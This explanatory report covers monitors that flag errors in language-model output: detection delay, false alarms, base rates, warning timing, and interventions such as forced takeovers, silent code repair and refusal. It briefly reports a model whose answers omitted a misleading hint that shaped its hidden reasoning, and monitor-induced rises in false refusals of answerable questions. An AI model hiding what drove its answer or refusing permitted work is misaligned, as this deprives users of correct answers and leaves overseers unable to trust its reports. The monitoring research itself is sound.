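In the formula, γ is the smallest average number of tokens before a false alarm that the designer will accept. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between fabricated and supported text, which is the average of ℓ over fabricated tokens when p₀ and p₁ are exactly right. To keep false alarms to about one in γ tokens, the monitor must collect about ln(γ) units of evidence before it raises an alarm, and each fabricated token supplies D units on average. The bound holds in the limit of very rare false alarms, where Lorden proved that CUSUM reaches it.

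Itkin estimated D at about 3.5 for the 33 features available to the study's detectors. These included statistics of the text, the original model's token probabilities, and the output of a program that judges whether one text supports another. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay is then ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

That figure is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The calculation treats the features of neighbouring tokens as independent, but several of them are averages over a stretch of text, so the real floor is probably higher. Another method estimated D at 2.8, which gave a floor of 1.6 tokens. The actual detectors were much slower than either estimate.

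### What the detectors achieved

Itkin set every detector's threshold to allow one false alarm per 100 supported tokens, then tested the detectors on 2,700 RAGTruth answers, 943 of which contained a fabrication. The linear detector is a weighted sum of the features, much like the simplest probe. Boosted trees can also use combinations of features but, like the linear detector, they judge each token separately. The learned detector is a small recurrent network that reads the tokens in order and carries information forward from earlier ones.

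| Detector | Average delay on the fabrications it caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted trees | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Learned, score compared directly with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Learned, with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| Lorden's floor | 1.3 tokens | |

The learned detector reacts in 11 to 13 tokens, less than half the linear detector's delay, but both catch under a third of the fabrications. Averaging the delay over only the fabrications caught makes a monitor that misses the hard cases look better than it is. Itkin therefore also computed a delay that counts each miss as all the tokens left in the answer. By that measure, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens, about half of a typical 120-token answer.

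Some of the misses are due to false alarms. The test stops at the first alarm, so a monitor that goes off before the fabrication starts fails on that answer even if it would have caught the fabrication later. This probably explains why the learned detector with CUSUM caught more fabrications when Itkin allowed fewer false alarms: 19% at one per 50 tokens, 24% at one per 100, and 32% at one per 200. A low threshold can therefore reduce detections as well as annoy the user. The test also counts an alarm as a catch even if it comes after the fabricated passage has ended. The average delay was 11.5 tokens and the average passage was 11, so many of the successful alarms must have come after the user had read the whole fabrication.

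Most of the learned detector's speed comes from scoring individual tokens better. Moving from the linear detector to boosted trees cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding up the boosted trees' scores with CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. The recurrent network's further advantage of 1.9 tokens was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between 11.5 tokens and the floor also comes mainly from the scores. By Itkin's calculation, the learned score extracts only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of evidence per token that the features contain.

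Recalibrating the score can't close that gap, because multiplying every score by the same factor only changes the threshold. Itkin also had the original model answer each question five more times and gave the detector the disagreements as extra features, but this made no measurable difference. Itkin suggests that signals from inside the model would be better evidence, which would mean combining this approach with probes like those of Obeso and colleagues. The results come from one collection, which includes answers from models as old as Llama 2, so the exact delays may not apply to current systems.

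### From false alarms per token to false alarms per answer

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, the monitor has 120 chances to raise a false alarm during a 120-token answer. If these were independent, a correct answer would avoid false alarms with probability 0.99¹²⁰, or about 0.30, so about 70% of correct answers would trigger at least one. The learned detector's scores on neighbouring tokens are very similar, so its false alarms are probably concentrated in fewer answers, but the average is still 1.2 false alarms for every 120 correct tokens.

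To keep false alarms to 1% of correct answers, the monitor could raise only one in about 12,000 tokens. By Lorden's formula, the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length between false alarms, so the minimum delay would rise from 1.3 to 2.7 tokens. For a detector that extracts 0.78 units of evidence per token, it would rise from 6 to 12 tokens, and the learned detector was already about twice as slow as the formula predicts. Few fabricated passages last that long, so the stricter limit would mostly make the monitor miss errors rather than flag them late.

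A designer can avoid the conversion by setting the threshold on whole answers from the start. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, score each step of an answer for how likely it is to be sound, and raise an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold. A correct answer causes a false alarm only if its lowest score is below the threshold. The designer therefore collects answers known to be correct, notes the lowest score in each, and chooses a threshold that only a tolerable share of them fall below. A small correction allows for the limited size of the sample:

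(n/(n + 1)) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of correct answers collected, R is the share of them that would trigger an alarm, and ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 99 answers and a limit of 5%, at most four of them may trigger an alarm.

Schirmer and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems answered by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26% right. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits, and the alarms on wrong answers came roughly halfway through. This timing doesn't measure the detection delay, because the researchers knew whether the final answer was wrong but not where the error began.

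The quality of the score again mattered more than the rule applied to it. With false alarms limited to about 30%, a separate model trained to judge mathematical steps caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong answers, while Mistral's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, caught about half.

A more elaborate method, *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), computes after each step how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. With exact probabilities, it could keep false alarms below 5% of successful runs by flagging a run only when the ratio reached 20, however long the run lasted. In practice the probabilities have to be estimated, so the researchers set the threshold from the highest ratio that each successful run in a sample reached. By their formula, 95% confidence that false alarms stay below 5% requires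 a sample of at least 59 successful runs, and a limit of 1% requires at least 299.

It is unclear whether the extra work leads to earlier alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues report that their method stops failing runs sooner than a plain threshold on the scores. Schirmer and colleagues compared the two on their own material and found that the plain threshold flagged wrong answers much earlier.

All of these guarantees assume that future answers resemble the sample. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) shows that a threshold can fail badly when they don't. It tested a CUSUM alarm that learns from an AI agent's successful runs and detects departures from them. After calibration on one small open-weight model, the alarm flagged 75% of another model's successful runs on matched tasks with the same tools. Its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, but reached 0.89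 when the alarm was calibrated on the second model's own runs. Burdisso and colleagues' detectors had a milder version of this problem with new dialogues from the same model. A company that replaces the model behind its chatbot should therefore expect to set the monitor's threshold again.

Dubey also found that many failures end too soon for an alarm that accumulates evidence to catch them. In an outside collection of agent runs, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of the first mistake. The alarm ranked failed runs above successful ones fairly well (AUC 0.75), but it caught only 4.8% of the failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. In Dubey's own runs, when at least nine steps remained after the mistake, an alarm with a memory caught 40 percentage points more of the failures than one without. When three or fewer steps remained, the difference was nine points. The tenant's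 answer is closer to the short case because it ends soon after the wrong date.

### Why most warnings can be false

A low false-alarm rate per answer does not ensure that a user can believe a warning, because precision also depends on the base rate. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of wrong answers and only 5% of correct ones. For 10,000 answers:

| | 35% wrong | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
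| Wrong answers | 3,500 | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 3,150 | 450 | 90 |
| Correct answers flagged | 325 | 475 | 495 |
| Precision | 91% | 49% | 15% |

The first column is close to the share of answers in Itkin's test set that contain a fabrication. If a monitor has excellent results on such a test set, about half of its warnings would still be false with a chatbot that errs in 5% of its answers, and 85% would be false with one that errs in 1%.

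So when the model improves, the same monitor's warnings are less likely to be correct. The user of the better chatbot sees slightly more false alarms, 495 instead of 475, but only a fifth as many correct warnings. The user is still better off overall because the monitor misses 10 wrong answers instead of 50, though the warnings alone don't show this. To keep precision at about 50% when only 1% of answers are wrong, the monitor would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of correct answers to 0.9% without catching fewer errors.

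That may be harder than it looks from the arithmetic, because a better model's remaining errors are unlikely to be the obvious ones. Obeso and colleagues' probes did worse on text from larger models, and Yeadon and colleagues' monitors did poorly on difficult physics. If a monitor catches a smaller share of errors as the base rate falls, precision drops further than in the table.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that most collision warnings will be false, even when the sensor is sensitive and its false-alarm rate is low. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had described the same base-rate problem for automated detectors generally, and noted that operators often respond to such warnings slowly or not at all.

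Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, added that the base rate depends partly on the person receiving the warnings. A skilled operator prevents many of the events the system is meant to detect, so a larger share of the warnings they receive are false. A tenant who pastes in the whole clause and asks a precise question probably gets fewer wrong answers than one who asks vaguely, and so has less reason to believe any particular flag. A monitor's precision in a laboratory test is therefore a poor predictor of its precision for a given user.

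A second check can improve precision. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (2017), an article on military sensors, recommends arranging imperfect detectors in tiers. If a second monitor as good as the first checked only the flagged answers, and the two made mistakes independently, both would flag 81 of the 100 wrong answers in the last column, along with about 25 correct ones. Precision would rise from 15% to 77%.

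Two language models reading the same text will often make the same mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller. It should be largest when the monitors use different evidence. Dubey compared an alarm based on an agent's behaviour with a language model acting as judge. The judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted material had entered the agent's context. The alarm caught all of the corrupted-context cases. The second check improves precision but also delays the warning.

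### What a warning is worth

Precision alone can't settle where the threshold should be, because errors and interruptions have different costs. Let p be the probability that the text is wrong, b the benefit of a warning when it is, and c the cost of a needless interruption. A warning gains b with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so it is worth giving when:

p · b > (1 − p) · c

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p · (b + c) > c, and so the rule is to warn when:

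p > c/(b + c)

If a missed error is as bad as a needless interruption, the threshold for warning the user is a 50% chance of error. If a missed error is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives a rule of this kind for software that offers help without being asked. Its example is LookOut, a program that read incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and could open the calendar unprompted. Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four combinations of whether the program acts and whether the user wants help. The threshold is the probability at which acting and not acting have the same expected value. In the formula above, b is the difference in value between acting and not acting when the user wants help, and c is the difference when the user doesn't.

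In the tenant's case, suppose a needless check of the contract costs €2 worth of time and annoyance. The threshold then depends on what the flagged text could cost the tenant:

| Possible error | Benefit of catching it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in the letter | €1 | 67% |
| Wrong day for the removal van | €40 | 5% |
| Wrong end date for the lease | €200 | 1% |

A monitor that is 60% sure of an error should therefore flag the end date but not the typo. A single threshold for the whole answer would get one of them wrong, so a good monitor needs a rough estimate of how the user will use each part of the text.

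The threshold also depends on the user's situation. Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. If the tenant is on the phone to the landlord and an interruption costs €20, the threshold for the end date rises from 1% to 9%. Being rushed can lower the threshold, since a user in a hurry may lose more without help.

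Warnings can be useful even when their precision is low. They do more good than harm on average as long as their precision exceeds c/(b + c), where b is the benefit of catching an error and c is the harm of a needless interruption. At a precision of 15%, b has to be at least about 5.5 times c. That is easily true for errors in lease dates or drug doses, but probably not for errors in film trivia.

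The calculation needs a real probability, and a monitor's raw score often isn't one. A probe that has learned from answers in which a third of the names are invented will overestimate the risk in a model that invents one name in a hundred. The designer can correct for this by separating the monitor's evidence from the base rate. Let L be how many times more often the monitor gives a certain output on wrong text than on correct text, and π the base rate. The rule then becomes:

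L > (c/b) · (1 − π)/π

In the earlier example, a flag appears on 90% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, so L = 18. When the base rate of errors, π, falls from 5% to 1%, (1 − π)/π rises from 19 to 99, so L must be about five times as large to justify the same warning. A company therefore has a second reason to reset the threshold whenever it improves the model, even if the monitor's scores behave as before.

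Horvitz also considered asking the user a question as an option between acting and doing nothing. A question bothers the user less than an unwanted action but helps less than a wanted one. Suppose that, compared with silence, asking the tenant to confirm the date gains €60 if the date is wrong and costs €1 if it is right, while stopping the answer gains €100 if the date is wrong and costs €10 if it is right. Silence is then best when the probability that the date is wrong is below about 2%, a question is best between 2% and 18%, and stopping is best above 18%. LookOut used two such thresholds and let users set them directly.

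### What the cost rule leaves out

The cost rule treats each warning as if it were the only one. In practice every warning changes how people respond to the next, and a run of false ones produces alert fatigue. A false alarm therefore costs more than the interruption itself, because it makes later warnings less effective. If k stands for that future loss, the threshold becomes:

p > (c + k)/(b + c + k)

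Even a small effect on later behaviour can outweigh a false alarm's immediate cost. Suppose each false alarm makes the tenant one percentage point less likely to heed future warnings, and those warnings would be about ten errors that cost €200 each. Then k is 0.01 × 10 × €200 = €20, and the threshold for the end date rises from 1% to about 10%. These numbers are invented, and a designer would have to estimate k from how real users behave over many conversations. A correct warning may also make the next one more effective, which would lower the threshold.

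The threshold that makes the monitor most accurate may not lead its user to the best decisions. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) gives the example of a smoke alarm set to react to the faintest trace of smoke. The alarm misses fewer fires, but if residents learn to ignore it, they may respond to fewer fires than they would with a less sensitive alarm.

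The experiment tested two thresholds with 47 participants, who edited passages using a simulated spell-checker that highlighted suspicious words without suggesting corrections. This task is similar to checking a letter written by a chatbot. The sensitive setting marked every misspelling but also some correct words. The other setting marked fewer correct words but missed some misspellings. Both settings made the same total number of mistakes within each level of difficulty, so they differed only in the balance between misses and false alarms.

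Which setting worked better depended on the participant's editing skill and the difficulty of the passage. On easy passages, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the setting that raised fewer false alarms. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the choice made almost no difference to the better editors. Averaged over all participants, the differences were small. Participants left 6.8 errors on easy passages with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the other, and 11.6 and 12.0 on difficult passages.

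The evidence for this pattern is modest. Gadala and colleagues ran eight analyses of whether the best threshold depends on ability alone, and only one was statistically significant. Three of four analyses supported the claim that it depends on ability and difficulty together. They sorted people into better and weaker editors by their errors in the same passages, and a separate spelling test gave less consistent results. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the idea that one threshold suits everyone, even for a single tool and a single task.

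Letting users choose the threshold may not help. Thirty-five participants said which setting they preferred, and they picked the one with which they had made fewer errors no more often than the other. Better spellers were no better at choosing, and neither were participants for whom the setting made a large difference. Gadala and colleagues recommend that suppliers test each tool on its intended users and tasks and use the results to choose the settings. This is difficult for a general chatbot because the same person may ask it about both a lease and a film.

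## Correcting the error before the user is warned

Warnings distract users, and a false one makes the next easier to ignore. A language model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier false alarms, so a monitor can risk more of them when it warns the model instead. If the model fixes the mistake while the text is still hidden, the user never sees it. The text may be hidden because it is in the reasoning before the answer or in a draft that the service holds back. Once the user has read the mistake, any change is a visible correction.

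The possible interventions differ mainly in how easily the model or the user can recover from a false alarm:

| Intervention | In the tenant's case | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reminding the model | A note asks it to recheck the date | It can dismiss the note and carry on |
| Making it repair a draft | A note objects to the date and suggests how to recount | It can keep the date, but may replace a right one with a wrong one |
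| Stopping the reasoning | It has to answer with what it has so far | It loses the chance to find its own mistakes |
| Declining to answer | The tenant gets a refusal | The tenant loses a correct answer |

### A reminder first, then a takeover

*SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines a reminder with a forced stop or refusal. The system pairs a reasoning model with Jev, a fast model from TypeSafe AI. Jev receives a passage and a statement about it, and returns only the probability that the statement is true.

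The researchers wrote statements for two faults. The first is overthinking, in which the model has reached an answer and keeps rechecking it without naming a specific concern. The second occurs with unanswerable questions, when the model has identified missing or contradictory information but still tries to produce a definite answer, for example by assuming a value. Both statements describe behaviour visible in the text, so Jev never has to judge whether an answer is right. SOMA would therefore miss the tenant's miscounted date. It could help if the tenant had forgotten to paste in the notice clause and the chatbot had identified the gap but still assumed a notice period of one month.

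The system works in five steps:

1. After every 256 tokens of reasoning, the model continues to the next line break, for at most 128 more tokens, and pauses.
2. Jev reads the question, the latest part of the reasoning and the statement, and returns a probability p. It does not see any reminders.
3. The controller converts p into evidence, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive above 50% and negative below. It adds this to a running total S that can't fall below zero, as in the CUSUM rule.
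4. When S first rises above zero, the controller inserts a reminder into the reasoning and resets S to zero.
5. If S then reaches a threshold h, the controller takes over. If the next scores bring S back to zero first, the episode ends, and a later rise leads to a new reminder.

One test question asked for 2 + 4 + 6 + ⋯ + 34 divided by 3 + 6 + 9 + ⋯, with the last term of the second sum missing. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B noticed the gap and began looking for a value to assume. With h = 4, the scores developed like this:

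| Token | p | Evidence | S | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Reminder, S reset to 0 |
| 645 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 1.7 | None |
| 925 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 3.7 | None |
| 1,309 | 0.94 | 2.8 | 6.5 | Takeover |

After a reminder to check again whether the problem gave enough information, the model kept searching for an implied endpoint. The takeover then inserted a fixed sentence saying that the problem could not be answered as stated, filled in "I don't know" as the answer, and left the model to explain why. The model wrote that the last term of the denominator was missing. The response took 1,392 tokens in total. Without SOMA, the same model used 6,148 tokens, assumed both sums had 17 terms, and answered 2/3.

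Qian and colleagues tested SOMA on two 8-billion-parameter models. When used against overthinking, it shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 36% and a DeepSeek model's by 16%, while average accuracy rose by less than half a point for both. These reductions don't count the calls to Jev, and the researchers did not measure how much time the pauses add. On unanswerable questions, the rate at which Qwen3-8B declined to answer rose from 70.5% to 87.2%, and the DeepSeek model's rose from 38.2% to 59.4%. False refusals also rose, from 2.4% to 8.0% of answerable questions for Qwen3-8B and from 2.1% to 4.8% for the DeepSeek model.

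Almost all of the improvement on unanswerable questions came from the takeovers. On a subset of the test, reminders alone raised Qwen3-8B's rate of declining to answer only from 72% to 74%, while the full system reached 92%. A model that has voiced a doubt and carried on will usually also carry on after a polite request to reconsider. Reminders helped more with overthinking, where they cut reasoning by 16% on their own, and adding takeovers increased the reduction to 42%.

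Half of the questions in the refusal test were unanswerable, which makes the trade-off look better than it would for a chatbot that gets few such questions. Qwen3-8B gained 16.7 correct refusals per 100 unanswerable questions and lost 3.8 correct answers per 100 answerable ones. If only 5% of questions were unanswerable, it would give about 8 more correct refusals and 36 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions. The gains and losses would be equal if about 19% of questions were unanswerable.

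### Counting right answers turned wrong

Because the model can't undo a takeover, Qian and colleagues choose h by counting the damage that takeovers do. On 200 practice questions for each fault, they compare the model's results under each candidate threshold with its results when nothing intervenes:

L(h) = Σ c₀(q) · (1 − c_h(q))

Here c₀(q) is 1 if the model answers question q correctly on its own and 0 if it doesn't, and c_h(q) is the same measure for the model under SOMA with threshold h. A question therefore adds 1 to the total only if the intervention turned a right answer into a wrong one. Among the thresholds that do the least damage, the researchers choose the lowest because it stops the model soonest. A designer can also accept a little more damage to stop the model earlier.

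The resulting thresholds (h) differ greatly. For overthinking in Qwen3-8B, h is 0.25, so one score above 56% after the reminder triggers a takeover. SOMA took over on 161 of the 200 practice questions, turning three wrong answers right and one right answer wrong. For unanswerable questions, h is 4, so a takeover requires one score above 98% or several lower ones. SOMA took over 30 times, correcting 18 responses and spoiling three.

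So few answers were spoiled that one more or one fewer could change the choice of threshold. The rule also doesn't count the answers that takeovers correct, so it would select a threshold that spoils one answer and corrects none over a threshold that spoils two and corrects thirty.

In one failure, a takeover stopped the model from correcting its own error. The DeepSeek model was calculating the eighth term of a geometric sequence and simplified a fraction incorrectly, getting 81/625 instead of 243/625. It began to recheck the result, received a reminder, and kept rechecking. Jev gave an 85% probability of overthinking, which pushed S past the threshold of 1.5, and the takeover made 81/625 the final answer. When the researchers let the same run continue, the model immediately found the inconsistency and reached the right answer. Jev had described the behaviour correctly, since the model was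 rechecking a finished answer without naming a concern, but in this case the recheck was useful.

### Repairing code while it is still a draft

A monitor that can identify the specific mistake can give the model something more definite to act on. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for security flaws in code. Reasoning models tend to write a program in their chain of thought before delivering it. In six open-weight models, between 52% and almost 100% of the delivered lines had already appeared in the reasoning. After finishing the draft, the models wrote another 203 to 6,028 tokens of reasoning on average, which leaves time for a repair that the user never sees.

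SecReason checks each statement against security rules as soon as the model completes it. At the end of a function or code block, it also scans all the code so far to find flaws that span several lines, such as a user's input ending up in a system command. The checks took 0.9% of generation time on average. When a rule matches, the system pauses the model and inserts a warning with the name of the weakness, the offending code and a suggested fix. The model then continues from the same point. Each rule can trigger up to three interruptions.

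Han and colleagues tested repair on tasks for which a model had written working but insecure code at least once in five attempts. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with secure, working code. In the middle column, the model received the same warnings after finishing and rewrote its whole answer.

| Model and set of tasks | No warnings | Warnings after the answer | Warnings during reasoning |
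|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, CWEval | 14.4 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, SecCodeBench | 10.8 | 67.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, CWEval | 4.5 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, SecCodeBench | 8.6 | 77.3 | 81.4 |

Earlier warnings gave slightly better code, though for Gemma the difference could be due to chance. The saving in computation was clearer, since repairing the finished answer took 1.5 to 2.4 times as many tokens.

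These success rates depend on rules fitted to the test. An AI agent wrote the rules from the two models' own answers to the same tasks. When the agent wrote rules from only half of the tasks, they caught 97.0% of the insecure programs in that half and 7.0% in the other half. With off-the-shelf rules, Qwen delivered secure, working code in 27.7% of runs and Gemma in 23.2%, up from 12.6% and 6.9% without warnings. The experiment is good evidence that these models can repair a flaw once a monitor points to it, but it provides only weak evidence that a monitor will find flaws in unfamiliar code.

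Much of the benefit came from the suggested fix. Removing that line from the warning lowered success by 20 percentage points for Qwen and 26 for Gemma, even though the warning still named the weakness and quoted the code. By analogy, a note telling the tenant's chatbot to extend the notice to the end of the month should help more than one asking it to recheck the date.

Repairs also broke some programs. On SecCodeBench, the share of runs whose code did not work rose from 9.2% to 24.1% for Qwen and from 2.3% to 17.7% for Gemma. Most of the broken programs failed to compile, usually because the repair called functions that the installed libraries lacked. Others rejected legitimate input because the new security checks were too strict. When a warning landed in the middle of a code block, runs succeeded 72.4% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the other runs. Interrupting half-written code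 may therefore do harm, although harder tasks could explain part of the difference.

Han and colleagues measured the effect of false alarms by installing rules that flagged harmless code in 15 tasks that both models solved securely. One rule, for example, flagged any use of Python's hashing library in a task that required hashing. The share of programs that did not work rose by at most 4.0 percentage points when warnings came during the reasoning, and by up to 10.7 points when they came after the answer.

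The models' reasoning suggests why. In a sample of 93 runs with a false warning during the reasoning, the model rejected the warning in 45%, compared the suggested fix with its plan before acting in 38%, and carried on without addressing the warning in 17%. When the same warning came after the answer, the model accepted it in 75% of cases, treating it as a new instruction.

### Declining to answer

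Obeso and colleagues tested the most drastic intervention on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. As soon as their probe gave any token a score above 0.5, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, while the share of questions it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. For 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

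| | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |
| No answer | 239 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones, or about four wrong answers for each right one. This trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Even so, half of the remaining answers were wrong. A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, started at 5.5% accuracy and reached only 11.3%.

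The trade-off looks acceptable mainly because the model was wrong so often. If the probe stopped the same shares of right and wrong answers in a chatbot that errs 5% of the time, it would stop 519 right answers and 41 wrong ones out of every 1,000. A more accurate model would probably set off the probe less often when it is right, but the improvement would have to be very large to make the trade-off acceptable.

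Refusal is even less suited to long answers, where a single false alarm discards the whole answer. At the threshold where the probe wrongly marks 10% of real entities, an answer with 50 real entities would have a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of avoiding a false alarm if the errors were independent. The tenant would lose the correct summary of the clause along with the wrong date.

### When silent repair pays

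Sending the alarm to the model removes the cost of interrupting a person, but adds the risk of spoiling correct text. Let r be the probability that the model repairs a real error and s the probability that it spoils correct text after a false alarm. If a spoiled passage does as much harm as an original error, b, and the computation costs almost nothing, a repair is worth attempting when:

p · r · b > (1 − p) · s · b

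The harm b cancels out, which leaves p > s/(r + s). Han and colleagues' results suggest that r is around 80% and s around 4% under favourable conditions, which gives a threshold of about 5%. This threshold is the same for a typo as for the end date of a lease. By contrast, interrupting the tenant over a typo was worthwhile only when p was above 67%. Silent repair therefore adds most to a monitor's usefulness for small errors, which would rarely justify a warning.

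The threshold is much higher when the model doesn't know the right answer. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, models that had stated a wrong fact could supply the correct one in only 2 of 111 cases. With r at 2% and s still at 4%, silent repair would be worthwhile only above a 67% chance of error. Such a model needs a document to consult, or it will tend to replace one false claim with another.

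Some errors depend on facts that only the user has. The tenant's chatbot can recalculate the notice period, but it can't check whether the tenant will hand in the letter on 10 March. If the tenant hands it in on 2 April instead, the lease runs to 30 June. Vague requests, a common source of trouble in the chats that Shao and colleagues studied, pose the same problem, because a silent repair can only replace one guess with another.

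When a question seems to be missing information, asking the user is better than either repairing or refusing. SOMA's refusals work almost like a question when the model explains what is missing, since the user can supply it. But they can also be pointless. When asked which other expression divides a certain polynomial, Qwen3-8B found the intended factor, but its reasoning kept returning to whether the question should have included answer options. Jev's scores of 0.66 to 0.72 over five pauses together led to a refusal. The model could have given the factor and asked about the options, which would have taken the user a few seconds to answer.

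### Telling the user about a repair

A repaired answer reads as smoothly as one that never raised an alarm, but it is more likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, 5% of them wrong, the monitor flagged 450 wrong answers and 475 correct ones. If the model repairs 80% of the flagged errors and spoils 4% of the flagged correct answers, the results are:

| | Flagged and sent for repair | Never flagged |
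|---|---|---|
| Answers | 925 | 9,075 |
| Still or newly wrong | 109 | 50 |
| Share wrong | 11.8% | 0.6% |

Silent repair reduces wrong answers from 500 to 159 here, but about two-thirds of the remaining errors are in the 9% of answers that went through repair. The company knows which answers those are, but a user who isn't told which they are has to treat every answer alike.

Telling users about every repair would bring back many of the interruptions that silent repair avoids. Of the 925 notes, 816 would accompany a correct answer. By the cost rule, a note is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching an error is at least about 7.5 times the burden of a needless check. Errors about the lease's end date or the removal van meet that threshold, but a typo does not. There is also little reason to mention a warning that the model rejected without changing anything.

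A note is most useful if it records what changed, for example that the end date was first 30 April and is now 31 May, counted from a letter handed in on 10 March. Such a note is true whether or not the new date is right, so it is never strictly a false alarm, and it shows the tenant which assumption to check.

The model may be a poor choice to write the note. In Young's experiment, when models followed a misleading hint, the hint often appeared in their hidden reasoning but not in the answer. Following a hint is different from fixing an error, but a company should not assume that a model's answer will mention a correction. The service can instead generate the note from the monitor's log, which contains the alarm, the original text and the replacement.

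It is unclear how users would respond to such notes. Qian, Han, Obeso and their colleagues all scored the models' output without having users read it. A note about a corrected date might prompt the tenant to check the contract, or it might reassure the tenant that someone already has.

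## When to show the warning

When silent repair can't fix an error, the service has to warn the user and choose a moment for the warning. For the tenant's wrong end date, there are five possibilities:

| Moment | What the tenant has read or done | What the interruption costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | Asked the question | Almost nothing, but there is no error to point to yet |
| At the error | Read as far as the date | Breaks off reading in mid-sentence |
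| At the end of the sentence or section | Read the date, and perhaps the rent calculated from it | Less, because the tenant has finished one thought |
| After the answer | Read everything, and perhaps copied the letter | Doesn't break into the reading, but the tenant has to go back and work out what still holds |
| Before acting | Decided to send the letter or book the van | Holds up the tenant just when they want to be finished |

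A warning before the answer can only be general, such as a note that the chatbot sometimes miscounts dates. If the same note appears above every answer, it is justified only as often as the chatbot errs, which would be once in 20 answers at a 5% error rate. A later warning can address this particular date, but the longer the service waits, the more the tenant has to undo.

How late a warning comes depends on how far the tenant has read, which may be well behind the newest text on the screen. In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot streamed its answers at 25 tokens a second. Someone who reads four words a second reads only about five tokens a second. If the wrong date is the 200th token, the model writes it after 8 seconds and the tenant reaches it after about 38. At its average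 delay of 11.5 tokens, the fastest detector that Itkin tested would flag the date within half a second of the model writing it. Even a second model that took five seconds to check the step would finish long before the tenant reached the date.

A warning "at the error" can therefore often appear before the tenant reads the sentence. There is almost no time for this at the beginning of an answer, and none if the tenant skips straight to the letter.

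### Four ways to deliver an interruption

Much of the damage from an interruption comes when people try to return to what they were doing. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) gives the example of a Northwest Airlines crew preparing to leave Detroit. An air traffic controller interrupted them partway through their preflight checklist with a useful message, which gave new taxiing instructions and warned of possible wind shear. The crew never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

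McFarlane distinguishes four ways to deliver an interruption:

- **Immediate:** the message appears at once, and the user has to deal with it before continuing. The tenant would get a dialog box over the text.
- **Negotiated:** a brief signal announces the message, and the user decides when to open it, or whether to. The tenant would see a mark next to the date.
- **Mediated:** a program estimates how busy the user is and holds the message until a quieter moment.
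- **Scheduled:** messages arrive at fixed times. The tenant might get a list of doubtful points at the end of every answer.

To compare them, McFarlane had 36 people play a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. Each 4.5-minute round had 59 jumpers, and each jumper had to bounce at three different places to be saved. The players also had to complete 80 matching tasks per round, choosing the shape that matched another in colour or form. Each matching task covered the game while it kept running.

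In the immediate version, each matching task appeared as soon as it was due. In the negotiated version, the task flashed for 150 milliseconds, and players pressed a key to switch to it when they chose. The mediated version held tasks back while many jumpers were on the screen, but released them if too many piled up. The scheduled version switched to the waiting tasks every 25 seconds. Every player tried all four versions.

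| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpers saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Correct matches | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Prompt matches | Immediate | Negotiated and scheduled |
| Matches completed | Immediate and mediated | Negotiated and scheduled |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Players' preference | Negotiated and mediated | Immediate and scheduled |

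McFarlane concludes that the negotiated method, which lets people choose when to respond, is best overall, but that the immediate method is better where small delays matter. Forcing people to respond at once also made them worse at the matching task itself. The mediated method, in which a program timed interruptions using a crude estimate of workload, saved no more jumpers than interrupting at once, and the players judged their own free moments better than the program did.

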